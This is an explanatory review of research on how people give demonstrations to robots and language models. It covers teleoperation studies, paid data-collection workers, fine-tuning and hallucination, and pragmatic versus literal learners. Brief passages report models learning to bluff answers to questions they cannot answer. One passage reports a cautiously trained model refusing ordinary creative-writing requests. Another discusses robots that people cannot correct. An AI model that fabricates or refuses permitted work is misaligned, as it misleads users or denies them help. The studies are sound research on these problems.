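- If more than 5% of the actions score zero, the system rejects the demonstration. It replays the three least compatible stretches, along with a similar demonstration from the first operator.

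The table compares policies trained on the first operator's demonstrations alone with policies that also had demonstrations from newcomers.

| Task | Newcomers | First operator only | Plus unguided newcomers | Plus guided newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut onto a peg (simulated) | 16 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Hammer into a drawer (simulated) | 4 | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg from pan to plate (real robot) | 4 | 60% | 30% | 85% |

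On the food-plating task, the first operator had always tilted the pan forwards. Newcomers who got no guidance often tilted it sideways, and a policy trained on both methods moved sideways and forwards at once and failed. The same four newcomers learned to give compatible demonstrations after one or two rounds of feedback.

That result is striking, but it comes from very few people. They all gave their unguided demonstrations first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The hammer task has the same weakness. Only the round nut experiment assigned people to the two conditions at random. Guidance there raised the success rate by about 6 points over no guidance and by 2 over the first operator alone. It therefore worked better on this task than filtering the unguided demonstrations afterwards, which made almost no difference (9.7% instead of 9.6%).

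### Feedback after each attempt, and help during it

Operators can also aim for a general standard of good movement instead of one person's method. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Siemens that reviews each demonstration as soon as it ends. It scores the demonstration from 0 to 10 on how often the robot's movements came close to their limits, how jerky they were, how often the gripper opened and closed, and how long the robot stood still. A vision-language model, which can interpret images, also estimates the task's progress and notes when it goes backwards. A second model then writes advice on what went wrong, when, and what to change. After several failed handovers, for example, the advice was to hold the object at its very edge to leave room for the other hand.

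In 100 recordings, the system caught 24 of the 28 failures and wrongly flagged two successes as failures. It took 43 seconds to give advice, or 20 if it started analyzing during the recording, while a human expert needed about 15.

Three novices then used a humanoid robot to pass an object from one hand to the other and drop it in a bin, 30 times each. The one who got feedback succeeded in 87% of attempts, and the other two in 67% and 53%. Because only one person got feedback, the difference could easily come from the person rather than the feedback. The study suggests that people can learn to meet such a standard, but Narayanan and colleagues did not train a policy on the recordings, so it doesn't show whether meeting the standard makes people easier to copy.

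Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, did train policies. They gave operators a software *copilot* that adds a small correction to each command. The operator decides where to go and when to grip, and the copilot handles fine alignment and contact. The copilot learned this by trial and error in simulation, working with a simulated operator built from less than five minutes of real teleoperation.

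In one task, novices had to pick up a gear, fit it onto a shaft and mesh it with the gears on either side, with less than a millimeter to spare. Sha and colleagues used recordings from five randomly chosen participants to train two policies, one on demonstrations made with the copilot and the other on those made without it. They ran each policy 20 times.

| Demonstrations used | Measure | Without copilot | With copilot |
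|---|---|---|---|
| The successes from an equal number of attempts | Grasped the gear | 7/20 | 18/20 |
| | Inserted it | 1/20 | 11/20 |
| An equal number of successes | Grasped the gear | 6/20 | 19/20 |
| | Inserted it | 0/20 | 9/20 |

Sha and colleagues attribute the difference to consistency. It can't come from the number of successful demonstrations, which was the same with and without the copilot. Operators with the copilot approached, aligned and made contact in much the same way each time, while successful demonstrations without it often included large corrections, sudden recoveries and accidental contact. Like the detours that a poor interface causes, these movements can make a demonstration hard to learn from even when it succeeds.

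However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of consistency, because the copilot had practiced aligning gears and its corrections may have made the demonstrations better as well as more alike. It is also unclear how much the people changed. Sha and colleagues assumed that operators steer the same way with and without help, but they acknowledge that people may develop new strategies when a copilot helps them.

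### What filtering throws away

The sudden recoveries in the unaided recordings might have been useful, because a policy needs examples of what to do after a mistake. Methods like DAgger are designed to supply them. The policy trained with the copilot grasped the gear in 19 runs but failed to insert it in 10 of them, and smooth demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from a bad fit. The Siemens system would probably give a lower score to an operator who dropped an object and picked it up again, because the gripper would open and close more often and progress would go backwards.

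One of Gandhi and colleagues' smaller tests suggests that people need less guidance when they correct a robot than when they give complete demonstrations. Four operators watched the robot attempt the round nut task and took over only when it got stuck or made a mistake. Adding their corrections to the first operator's demonstrations raised the success rate from 13.3% to an average of about 26%, whether or not the operators had guidance on compatibility. Complete demonstrations from unguided people had made the policy worse. People who step in only when the robot has trouble have less opportunity to contradict what it already does well.

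The compatibility score partly allows for this, since it accepts any action in an unfamiliar situation. But it doesn't measure whether an action works. If the five networks confidently agree on a bad action, the score rejects a newcomer's correction, and in an unfamiliar situation it accepts clumsy actions along with good ones.

Unusual methods can also be worth keeping. Datres and colleagues point out that a robot arm can often reach the same point with its joints in different positions, and that a policy that has learned only one of these has no alternative when an obstacle blocks it. Similarly, if every demonstrator drives to the left of a post, the robot won't have learned to go right when a cart blocks the left. This is a reason to record the second method when the first is blocked, so that the robot can tell from the obstacle which one to use. Mixing the two at random in the same situation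 brings back the problem of averaging.

People also sometimes care which method they use. Under Gandhi and colleagues' system, the first operator's way counts as correct simply because it came first. In their example of pouring cereal and milk, if the first operator starts with the cereal, the system will steer everyone else towards doing the same, whatever they prefer. On the food-plating task, unguided newcomers finished in 264 steps on average, compared with 307 for the first operator. Guiding newcomers towards the first operator's slower method lengthened their demonstrations to 278 steps. Gandhi and colleagues reply that their tasks involve choices nobody cares about, and that people with strong preferences can record more demonstrations of their own. A later section covers cases where people change the values they show a machine.

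### Workers who record themselves for robots

Companies now collect demonstrations from very large numbers of people, and many of these companies pay for variety. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the startup Memories.ai, which pays gig workers to film tasks with a wearable camera, says it gathered more than a million hours of video in its first month of testing. Its chief executive said customers increasingly want a wider range of workplaces, tasks and camera angles, and that two people making coffee in different kitchens can provide useful variation. Customers also ask for wrist cameras, which show exactly when a hand touches an object. Software labels the actions afterward, but an Nvidia manager who works with the company said people still need to review unclear cases.

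Other workers follow a stricter routine. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes young men at Objectways, a data company in Karur, southern India, who wear head cameras and hold claws like a robot's grippers. They screw lids on and off about 100 times, using dozens of large and small plastic and metal bottles. The task stays the same while the objects vary, much as Belkhale and colleagues would recommend. The company also pays Americans to film their housework, because a grip that suits an Indian steel plate could break an American ceramic one.

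These people know what the recordings are for, as do many people doing similar work in China. *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (Hu, 2026) describes job listings that offer stay-at-home mothers and factory workers pay for collecting robot data. The Standard's *Chinas embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* gives a typical rate of about 20 yuan (less than three US dollars) an hour for people who wear sensors while they repeatedly tighten screws, pick fruit or fold clothes. According to the news site Scroll, the online retailer JD.com pays residents of a "data collection neighborhood" to film their chores and plans to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 other workers.

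Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur for $90 a month. By the time NPR interviewed her, she had worn a camera three times. Her employer had not told her that the recordings would train robots to do her job, and she learned this from the reporter. NPR found that many other workers seem to be required to record themselves without being told why.

Besides being unfair to the workers, this secrecy affects the data. People who don't know a robot will learn from them can't slow down for it, keep their hands in view or agree on a method, so their recordings are more varied and closer to ordinary work than an operator's demonstrations. The camera itself may still change how they act. People who think their employer is watching may work faster or more carefully than usual, and DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that many of the thousands of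 Indian factory workers who wear such cameras fear surveillance.

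## Demonstrations written for language models

People also produce demonstrations for language models. Some write the answers that a chatbot should give, and others do ordinary office work while software records their screens. They don't have to deal with the slow grippers or blocked cameras that complicate robot demonstrations. But a writer often knows things that the model doesn't, and can't tell which things those are.

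### Supervised fine-tuning as imitation

Developers first train a *base model* to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then turns it into an assistant by training it on prompts paired with good answers. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each word of an answer, given the prompt and the words before it. This is behavioral cloning with words as the actions. The model receives the same penalty for assigning a low probability to a word in the answer as a driving model does for assigning a low probability to the driver's steering.

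OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on answers written by about 40 contractors. It wanted the answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and told the contractors to put helpfulness first if these goals conflicted in a training example. All three goals concern the person who reads the answer. A writer could meet them by looking up an obscure fact and stating it correctly, whether or not that fact appeared in the model's earlier training data.

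### Why a correct answer can teach guessing

In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among those who argued that such answers teach a model to make things up. A question from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues' *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) illustrates the argument. They asked a base model where a place called Benedict is. On different attempts it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct Hubbard County.

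Suppose a writer looks this up and writes "Hubbard County", but the model is equally likely to name any of 1,000 places. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each answer as a single action.

- If the model says "I don't know" half the time and otherwise names a place at random, it gives Hubbard County a probability of 0.0005, for a penalty of 7.6.
- If it always names a place at random, the probability is 0.001 and the penalty is 6.9.

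Training therefore favors the model that always guesses, even though its guess is wrong 999 times out of 1,000. With enough repetition, the model can memorize the right answer for Benedict. That answer does not help with the next unfamiliar town, but the habit of naming a place carries over.

If the writer had put "I don't know", training would have favored the model that sometimes admits ignorance. But a writer who puts "I don't know" for a town that the model can locate teaches the model to withhold what it knows. The right demonstration depends on the model's knowledge, not the writer's. The hidden-block experiment had the same information gap, and operators who knew the block's location taught the robot to guess.

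### Training on known and unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar facts with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked the base model short factual questions, trying each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, one set at a time. For each set, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if no answer across all ten sets was right, and 36% of the questions met this definition.

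They then fine-tuned the model on various mixtures of known and unknown facts, always with the same total number of examples. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

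$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

$k$ and $u$ are the fractions of the training set that are known and unknown examples the model has learned. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned the other half too, its predicted score falls to 36.4%.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one kind of fact at a time. Overall accuracy in this table is low because the test includes many facts that the base model had not learned.

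| Base model's answers to the training questions | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, 50 passes | After 50 passes, on questions the base model reliably got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Right only in some random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

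In the last row, the model got nearly half of the easiest questions wrong after learning unrelated facts. The best training examples were facts that the model sometimes got right, because they also taught it to handle other facts of that kind. A writer who used only facts that every model is sure to know would therefore be too cautious.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the damage can spread to tasks outside the training data. The damage was greatest when every training example of a given type of fact was new to the model.

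### Forgetting or bluffing

These results fit Schulman's argument, but they also have another explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). In one model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy held steady.

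Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model was merely picking up a habit of guessing, in which case it shouldn't matter what the new facts were about. They taught it the countries of invented places. Some had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. After a million new facts, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points when the invented places had blended names, but by no more than 4 when they had codes.

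Kaplan and colleagues also made names that were partly code. With 10,000 new facts of each kind, the loss was larger when the network's internal representation of the new names was closer to that of real cities. It rose from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8, 7.2 and then 10.3 for the most city-like names. They conclude that the new facts interfere with similar old ones. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece.

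This is strong evidence about why models forget, but it doesn't settle whether they learn to make up answers. Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right, and a habit of always answering does no harm on those. The habit would show up on questions that the model could never answer, where it could instead say it doesn't know. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model is given a question it can't answer, its response imitates the responses paired with unknown facts in its training data.

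### Cutting answers down to what the model can recall

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) adds support for the bluffing argument. The researchers took 3,468 prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a collection of crowd-written conversations, and changed the answers to suit the model that would be trained on them.

In the main method, a second model splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim stays if at least two of the questions get a correct answer and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. About 79% of the factual claims passed. The second model then rewrites the answer without the claims that failed, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

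Becker and colleagues compared this with other ways of preparing the same data. They trained a small model, Qwen 3 4B, on each version and had it write biographies of 500 people, which they checked against Wikipedia.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the crowd wrote them | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Without claims that the model found improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
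| Without claims that the model could not recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| The base model's own answers to factual prompts | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| The base model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |

The percentages imply that removing what the model could not recall cut the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000. But it halved the number of supported claims, because the model refused to write half the biographies. Removing improbable claims left about 6,100 unsupported claims and lost almost none of the supported ones, which may be better for someone who wants an answer and can check it.

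The comparison that best isolates the cause used three training sets, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, that differed only in which factual claims the answers contained. When the model could recall all of the claims, it later refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. It refused 13 when it could recall half of the claims and 4 when it could recall none. The likely reason is that the model should answer when it can recall the facts and refuse when it can't, and that it can learn this rule only if the demonstrations follow it. Interference between similar names would not obviously produce this pattern, so each explanation may account for different errors.

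The test covers one model and one dataset, and the answers with more unknown claims were also somewhat shorter. As a side effect of the caution, the model trained on the main method's answers refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

### Answers that suit the model's abilities and wording

A model may have learned all the facts in an answer and still be unable to follow the reasoning. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) studied this by training small models to solve problems from demonstrations written by other models. The demonstrations contained either long or short reasoning and came from either a large or a smaller model. The small models often did worse when trained on long reasoning or on demonstrations from a large model. This *learnability gap* was usually smaller for models that already specialized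 in mathematics, and larger for base models than for ones already trained to follow instructions. Limited knowledge of the subject therefore seems to be part of the problem.

The learnability gap resembles the ability gap in robotics. A small model can reproduce the look of a long argument without being able to carry out each step. The best demonstration may then be plainer than the one the teacher would normally give. A later section covers software teachers that adjust to their student in this way.

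Becker and colleagues' table suggests that training a model on answers in its own words isn't enough for factual accuracy. Models trained on the base model's own answers did no better than models trained on the crowd's, because the base model had made up some of its claims. Its answers became more useful for training once software had removed the claims that Wikipedia didn't support. For facts, familiar wording seems to matter less than whether the content is both true and within the model's knowledge.

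### Software adapts, but do writers?

Nobody in these experiments wrote differently for the model's sake. Gekhman and colleagues took their questions and answers from a database. Becker and colleagues started with demonstrations that Open Assistant contributors had already written, and made all their changes with software. Kaplan and colleagues left the demonstrations unchanged but added a training penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model. This reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned the new ones.

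These studies show that adapted answers can help a model, but they don't measure whether or how human writers adapt. Writers would find it hard to adapt their answers unaided, because the main method of Becker and colleagues needed ten answers from the model to judge a single claim, and a writer at an ordinary screen doesn't see any of the model's answers.

A writing tool could show people the base model's own attempts at a question before they answer it. This might help writers, as seeing a virtual robot helped people giving demonstrations to robots, but writers could also become lazy and just tidy up the model's attempt.

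### When the writer uses AI

Some people who are paid to write already have an AI system do the work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowd workers used a language model when asked to summarize medical abstracts. The sample was only 44 workers, and the researchers inferred AI use from the text and keystroke records.

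A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that around 30% of workers used AI when they had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The summaries written with AI were good but more alike than those written without it.

These rates show that a label such as "human-written" is unreliable unless somebody checks it. They are three years old and come from general crowd work, so they don't measure how much of the writing in today's training data comes from AI.

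If a writer pastes in a chatbot's answer, the learner imitates the chatbot. The writer still chooses the prompt and decides whether the answer is good enough. The answer may also rest on facts that the chatbot has and the learner lacks, so it can teach the learner to guess, as a human expert's answer can. One chatbot's answers tend to be similar, which may make them easier to copy, but a company that hired many writers to get a range of human approaches would be paying repeatedly for one machine's approach.

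Becker and colleagues also used AI to rewrite human answers, but they did so openly and knew which model would learn from them. A crowd worker who does it secretly is adapting to the pay and the deadline, and the developer can't correct for a change it doesn't know about.

### Recording office work

Written answers do not show a model how to use a computer. In April 2026 Meta told its staff in the United States that it would record how they used theirs. *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which AI agents do most of the work and employees direct and review it.

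Meta wanted to train its models on behavior that people had not adapted for them. A spokesperson told the technology site LeadDev, in *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), that the models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers, such as how they navigate dropdown menus. If someone took a tidier route through a menu for the model's benefit, the example would no longer show how they normally use it.

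Meta also cared about who gave the demonstrations. *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, a WIRED article reposted by the University of Georgia, describes leaked audio of a staff meeting. At the meeting, Mark Zuckerberg said that AI models learn from watching very smart people, and that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire for the demonstrations.

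Unlike the textile worker in Karur, Meta's employees knew what the recordings were for, and many objected. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that they worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that some feared the data would help replace them. At first nobody could opt out. According to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*, in June, after more than 1,500 people had signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions. The petition later passed 1,800 signatures. Meta suspended the program after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. It was still suspended two months later, and Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

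Employees could change what the software recorded in several ways. Bosworth suggested that they avoid checking personal email on their work computers, and they could also pause the recording to do something private, such as booking a doctor's appointment. Anyone who did either kept those tasks out of the data. An agent trained on the rest would have fewer examples of tasks in which a mistake could expose someone's private information.

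An anonymous source told LeadDev that staff would do most of their real computer work on other devices, and LeadDev speculated that workers elsewhere might sabotage the training of their replacements. A Meta spokesperson told Allwork.Space that the company would not use the recordings to assess performance, which gave employees who believed it less reason to look busy. These are guesses about how people would respond, and none of the reports measured whether Meta's employees worked differently once the recording began.

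## How the learner interprets an adapted demonstration

In Ho and colleagues' colored-tile experiment, people who wanted to show that a color was safe often stepped onto it, off it and then on again. How such a loop affects a machine depends on how the machine learns.

A behavioral cloner copies loops in a demonstration. Suppose someone steps from a white tile onto an orange one, steps back, and then walks on to the goal. The recording now contains two different actions for the white tile. A policy that observes only its current position takes each with probability one half, so it makes one pointless loop per run on average, and two or more in a quarter of its runs. In the Maniformer experiments, robot policies also kept most of the extra distance in their operators' detours.

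A literal learner treats the loop as evidence and doesn't repeat it. If orange were dangerous, the person would have lost two points with every step onto it, so each extra visit makes it more likely that orange is safe. The learner can then plan its own direct route.

A pragmatic learner also draws conclusions from what the person left out. Suppose the person loops over orange and purple tiles but never touches a cyan one. A literal learner learns little about cyan, because an efficient path might have missed the cyan tiles anyway. A pragmatic learner concludes that cyan is probably dangerous, since a teacher would have shown it if it were safe.

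In the notation of the showing model, the pragmatic learner adds a fourth step after doing, observing and showing:

$$P_{\text{pragmatic}}(R \mid j) \propto P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R)\,P(R)$$

A literal learner uses $P_{\text{doing}}$ instead of $P_{\text{showing}}$. In the earlier example with goals X and Y, a literal learner that saw the person take the path to X that passes near Y assigned X a probability of 0.80. A pragmatic learner would assign it 0.999, because someone trying to show Y would almost never go that way. If the person was only doing the task, 0.80 is the right probability and the pragmatic learner is overconfident.

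### Grass or pavement

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates both ways a learner can misinterpret a demonstration. A robot is allowed on the pavement and has to work out from one demonstration whether it is also allowed on the grass. If the grass is off limits, everybody takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, someone who is just walking is equally likely to take either route, while someone who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

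Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, then sees the person take the pavement. If the person was just walking, the probability that the grass is off limits is now $1/(1 + 0.5)$, or 67%. If the person was teaching, it is 100%. A literal robot arrives at 67% and a pragmatic robot at 100%, whatever the person was doing. The literal robot is therefore underconfident when the person was teaching, while the pragmatic robot is overconfident when the person was just walking and may end up certain of something false.

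### Ranking the four pairings

Milli and Dragan proved that, under certain assumptions, the second mismatch always leads to a result at least as bad as the first. They start with a person $H_0$ who simply does the task, and define the other three players from there:

- The literal robot $R_0$ responds to $H_0$ in the best possible way.
- The teaching person $H_1$ takes the literal robot into account, and does at least as well with it as $H_0$ does.
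- The pragmatic robot $R_1$, which Milli and Dragan call pedagogic, responds to $H_1$ in the best possible way.

If $U(H, R)$ is the payoff that a person and a robot achieve together, the proof takes three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
U(H_1, R_1) &\ge U(H_1, R_0) && \text{because } R_1 \text{ is the best response to } H_1\\
U(H_1, R_0) &\ge U(H_0, R_0) && \text{because } H_1 \text{ does no worse than } H_0 \text{ with } R_0\\
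U(H_0, R_0) &\ge U(H_0, R_1) && \text{because } R_0 \text{ is the best response to } H_0
\end{aligned}
$$

The pairing of a teacher with a pragmatic robot therefore ranks first, and the pairing of a pragmatic robot with a person who is just doing the task ranks last. Both pairings with a literal robot rank in between.

The proof assumes that the person and the robot share one payoff, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. This payoff can be the reward they collect or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The person may be clumsy or irrational, as long as their teaching does not lower the payoff with a literal robot. The robot must meet a much stricter condition, because it needs an exact model of how that person teaches to respond optimally.

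We can put made-up numbers on the grass example. After the demonstration, the robot makes a trip of its own. Crossing the grass earns 10 points if the grass is allowed and loses 4 if it isn't, and going around earns nothing. A literal robot that has seen the person take the pavement still thinks there is a one in three chance that the grass is allowed. Crossing is then worth 0.67 points on average, so it crosses. A pragmatic robot goes around. If the grass is allowed half the time, the average scores are:

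| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person is teaching | 3 | 5 |
| Person is just walking | 3 | 2.5 |

The ranking holds, with a tie in the middle. The literal robot is safer in the sense that its worst score is 3, while the pragmatic robot's is 2.5. But with these numbers, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a fifth of people teach. The proof gives the order of the four payoffs but not how far apart they are, so a designer still has to find out how many people teach and how closely they follow the model.

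### A test on people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested this on the paths from the colored-tile experiment, for which Ho and colleagues had recruited 60 people. Each robot had to guess which of eight combinations of safe and dangerous colors was correct. The pragmatic robot assumed that people were trying both to earn points and to raise a literal robot's belief in the true reward. Both robots modeled people using settings that Ho's group had already chosen to match people's behavior.

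As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Contrary to the proof, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching. That difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that pragmatic inference did harm in this group, but there was no sign of the expected benefit.

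When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot performed best. Its trouble with real teachers therefore came from how they differed from the model.

Some people in the teaching group may not have been teaching, or not all the time. In the group that was only doing the task, the doing model fitted 89.7% of people better than the teaching model did. In the teaching group, the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0%. Milli and Dragan then simulated a group in which people followed the teaching model 70% of the time and the doing model otherwise. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed.

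They also simulated people who mix the two at every step:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \alpha\, P_{\text{teaching}}(a \mid s, R) + (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{doing}}(a \mid s, R)$$

An $\alpha$ of 0.5 fitted the teaching group best. Even an $\alpha$ of 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model, probably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some of the things people did. When every simulated person had an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time. When each had the $\alpha$ that best fitted a real participant, accuracy fell to 90%. Differences between people therefore lowered accuracy more than the mixing itself did.

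This explains only part of the result. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one, but with real people it did not. Milli and Dragan infer that people also depart from the teaching model in other ways, which the researchers could not identify, and that the literal robot tolerates these departures better. However, the evidence comes from one simple game between people, and people who teach a robot might follow the model more closely or less closely than the players did.

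### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot's guesses by giving it a more accurate model of people. The new model, the mixture model, predicted people's paths much better, but the robot's guesses were no more accurate. They explain how this can happen with a small example, adapted here as a choice of paths. Each person has one of two goals, A or B, and takes one of three paths. A learner has seen nine trips and is considering two models of how people choose their paths.

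| Path | Trips with goal A | Trips with goal B | Model 1, goal A | Model 1, goal B | Model 2, goal A | Model 2, goal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Right | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it makes the nine trips four times as probable as Model 2 does. Now suppose the learner sees only the paths and has to infer the goals, starting from the assumption that both goals are equally common. Under either model, the left path always means A and the right path always means B. For the middle path, Model 1 gives each goal a probability of 1/2, while Model 2 gives A 1/3 and B 2/3. Of the three people who took the middle path, one had goal A and two had goal B. The probability of getting all three right is $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$ with Model 1 and $(1/3)(2/3)^2 = 0.148$ with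 Model 2. (The paper misprints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result.)

Model 2 does better here because its error cancels out the learner's false assumption that the goals are equally common, when B was twice as common in the data. If the learner corrects that assumption, Model 1 scores 0.148 and Model 2 falls to 0.128. The example shows that improving one part of a flawed model can make its conclusions worse, not that accurate models are worse in general.

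There is also a more general reason why prediction and inference can come apart. For any model, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal}) = P(\text{goal} \mid \text{path})\,P(\text{path})$$

A model's prediction of which path a person will take toward a goal depends on how strongly the path indicates that goal and on how common the path is whatever the goal. Improving either estimate can improve the prediction, so a model might get better at predicting how often people loop without getting better at working out what the loops mean. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly to infer the goal accurately, but they note that this is much harder to compute.

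### The case for pragmatic learners

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had argued for pragmatic robots two years earlier. It models cooking in a simulated kitchen as a game of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot cook together and only the person knows the recipe.

In one example, the person wants soup but the robot believes that the meal is salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot, which assumes that the person acts as though the robot already knew the recipe, doesn't work out that the goal is soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad, and knew that the robot was watching, would have added spinach, so it concludes that the meal is soup. The person acts the same way in both cases, so the robots reach different conclusions only because they interpret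 the behavior differently.

Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal when there were four recipes. The parameter $\beta$ is the person's reliability.

| Person's reliability | Person ignores the robot's beliefs, literal robot | Person teaches, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
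| Never errs | 71% | 100% |

The gain is large unless the person acts very erratically. But in both columns the robot has the right model of the person, so these results do not conflict with those of Milli and Dragan. Fisac and colleagues did not test a pragmatic robot with a person who isn't teaching, and they used only simulated people.

A person and a robot can also settle on different conventions. Under one convention, a person presses a blue button to make the robot fetch a blue object. The opposite convention would work just as well if both followed it. People tend to agree on the more obvious one without discussion, but a robot that calculates its convention may arrive at one that nobody would guess.

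Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) answer the robustness objection differently in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They argue that a literal robot can leave people unable to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

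Suppose the robot starts with a belief of $b$ that the shape is wide, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape must do this, while someone who wants the tall shape could start with either block. A literal robot's belief in the wide shape therefore rises to at most

$$\frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

however reliable it assumes the person to be. If $b$ is 0.2, the new belief is 0.33, and the robot still puts its own block on top. Putting a block on top instead would spoil the wide shape. Whenever $b$ is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape has no way to get it.

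A pragmatic robot infers that a person who puts the first block at the side wants the wide shape, because someone who wanted the tall shape would have put it on top to make the goal unambiguous. In the ideal case, where people reliably choose the clearer action, the robot's probability for the wide shape rises to one. Choosing the clearer action has no downside for the person here, because the tall shape comes out the same whichever block goes on first.

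Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this makes the robot easier to control whether or not its model of the person is accurate. That is true for people who know the convention or can pick it up. Someone who wants the tall shape and doesn't think about the robot will put the first block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the wrong shape. If $b$ is 0.2 and people want the wide shape a fifth of the time, a literal robot builds the right shape in 80% of games. The pragmatic robot does so in all games with people who teach and 60% of games with people who don't, so it does better only if more than half of people teach. The paper contains no test with human participants.

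### Artificial teachers and learners

Experiments in which programs play both roles can test all four pairings. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) begins with a toy task of drawing two colored balls from a box. Drawing orange and then pink achieves two goals, so it is an ambiguous demonstration of either. A tutor that had learned to teach avoided this demonstration. The tutor also avoided drawing two orange balls, because the first orange ball left the goal unclear.

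The pragmatic learner in this task checked for signs of teaching before treating the tutor's choices as teaching. Most of the balls were purple, and if the tutor picked unexpectedly few of them five times in a row, the learner treated purple as useless. Learning was fastest when a teaching tutor was paired with a pragmatic learner. However, the rule does not reliably distinguish teaching from skill, since a tutor who is merely good at the task would also avoid useless balls.

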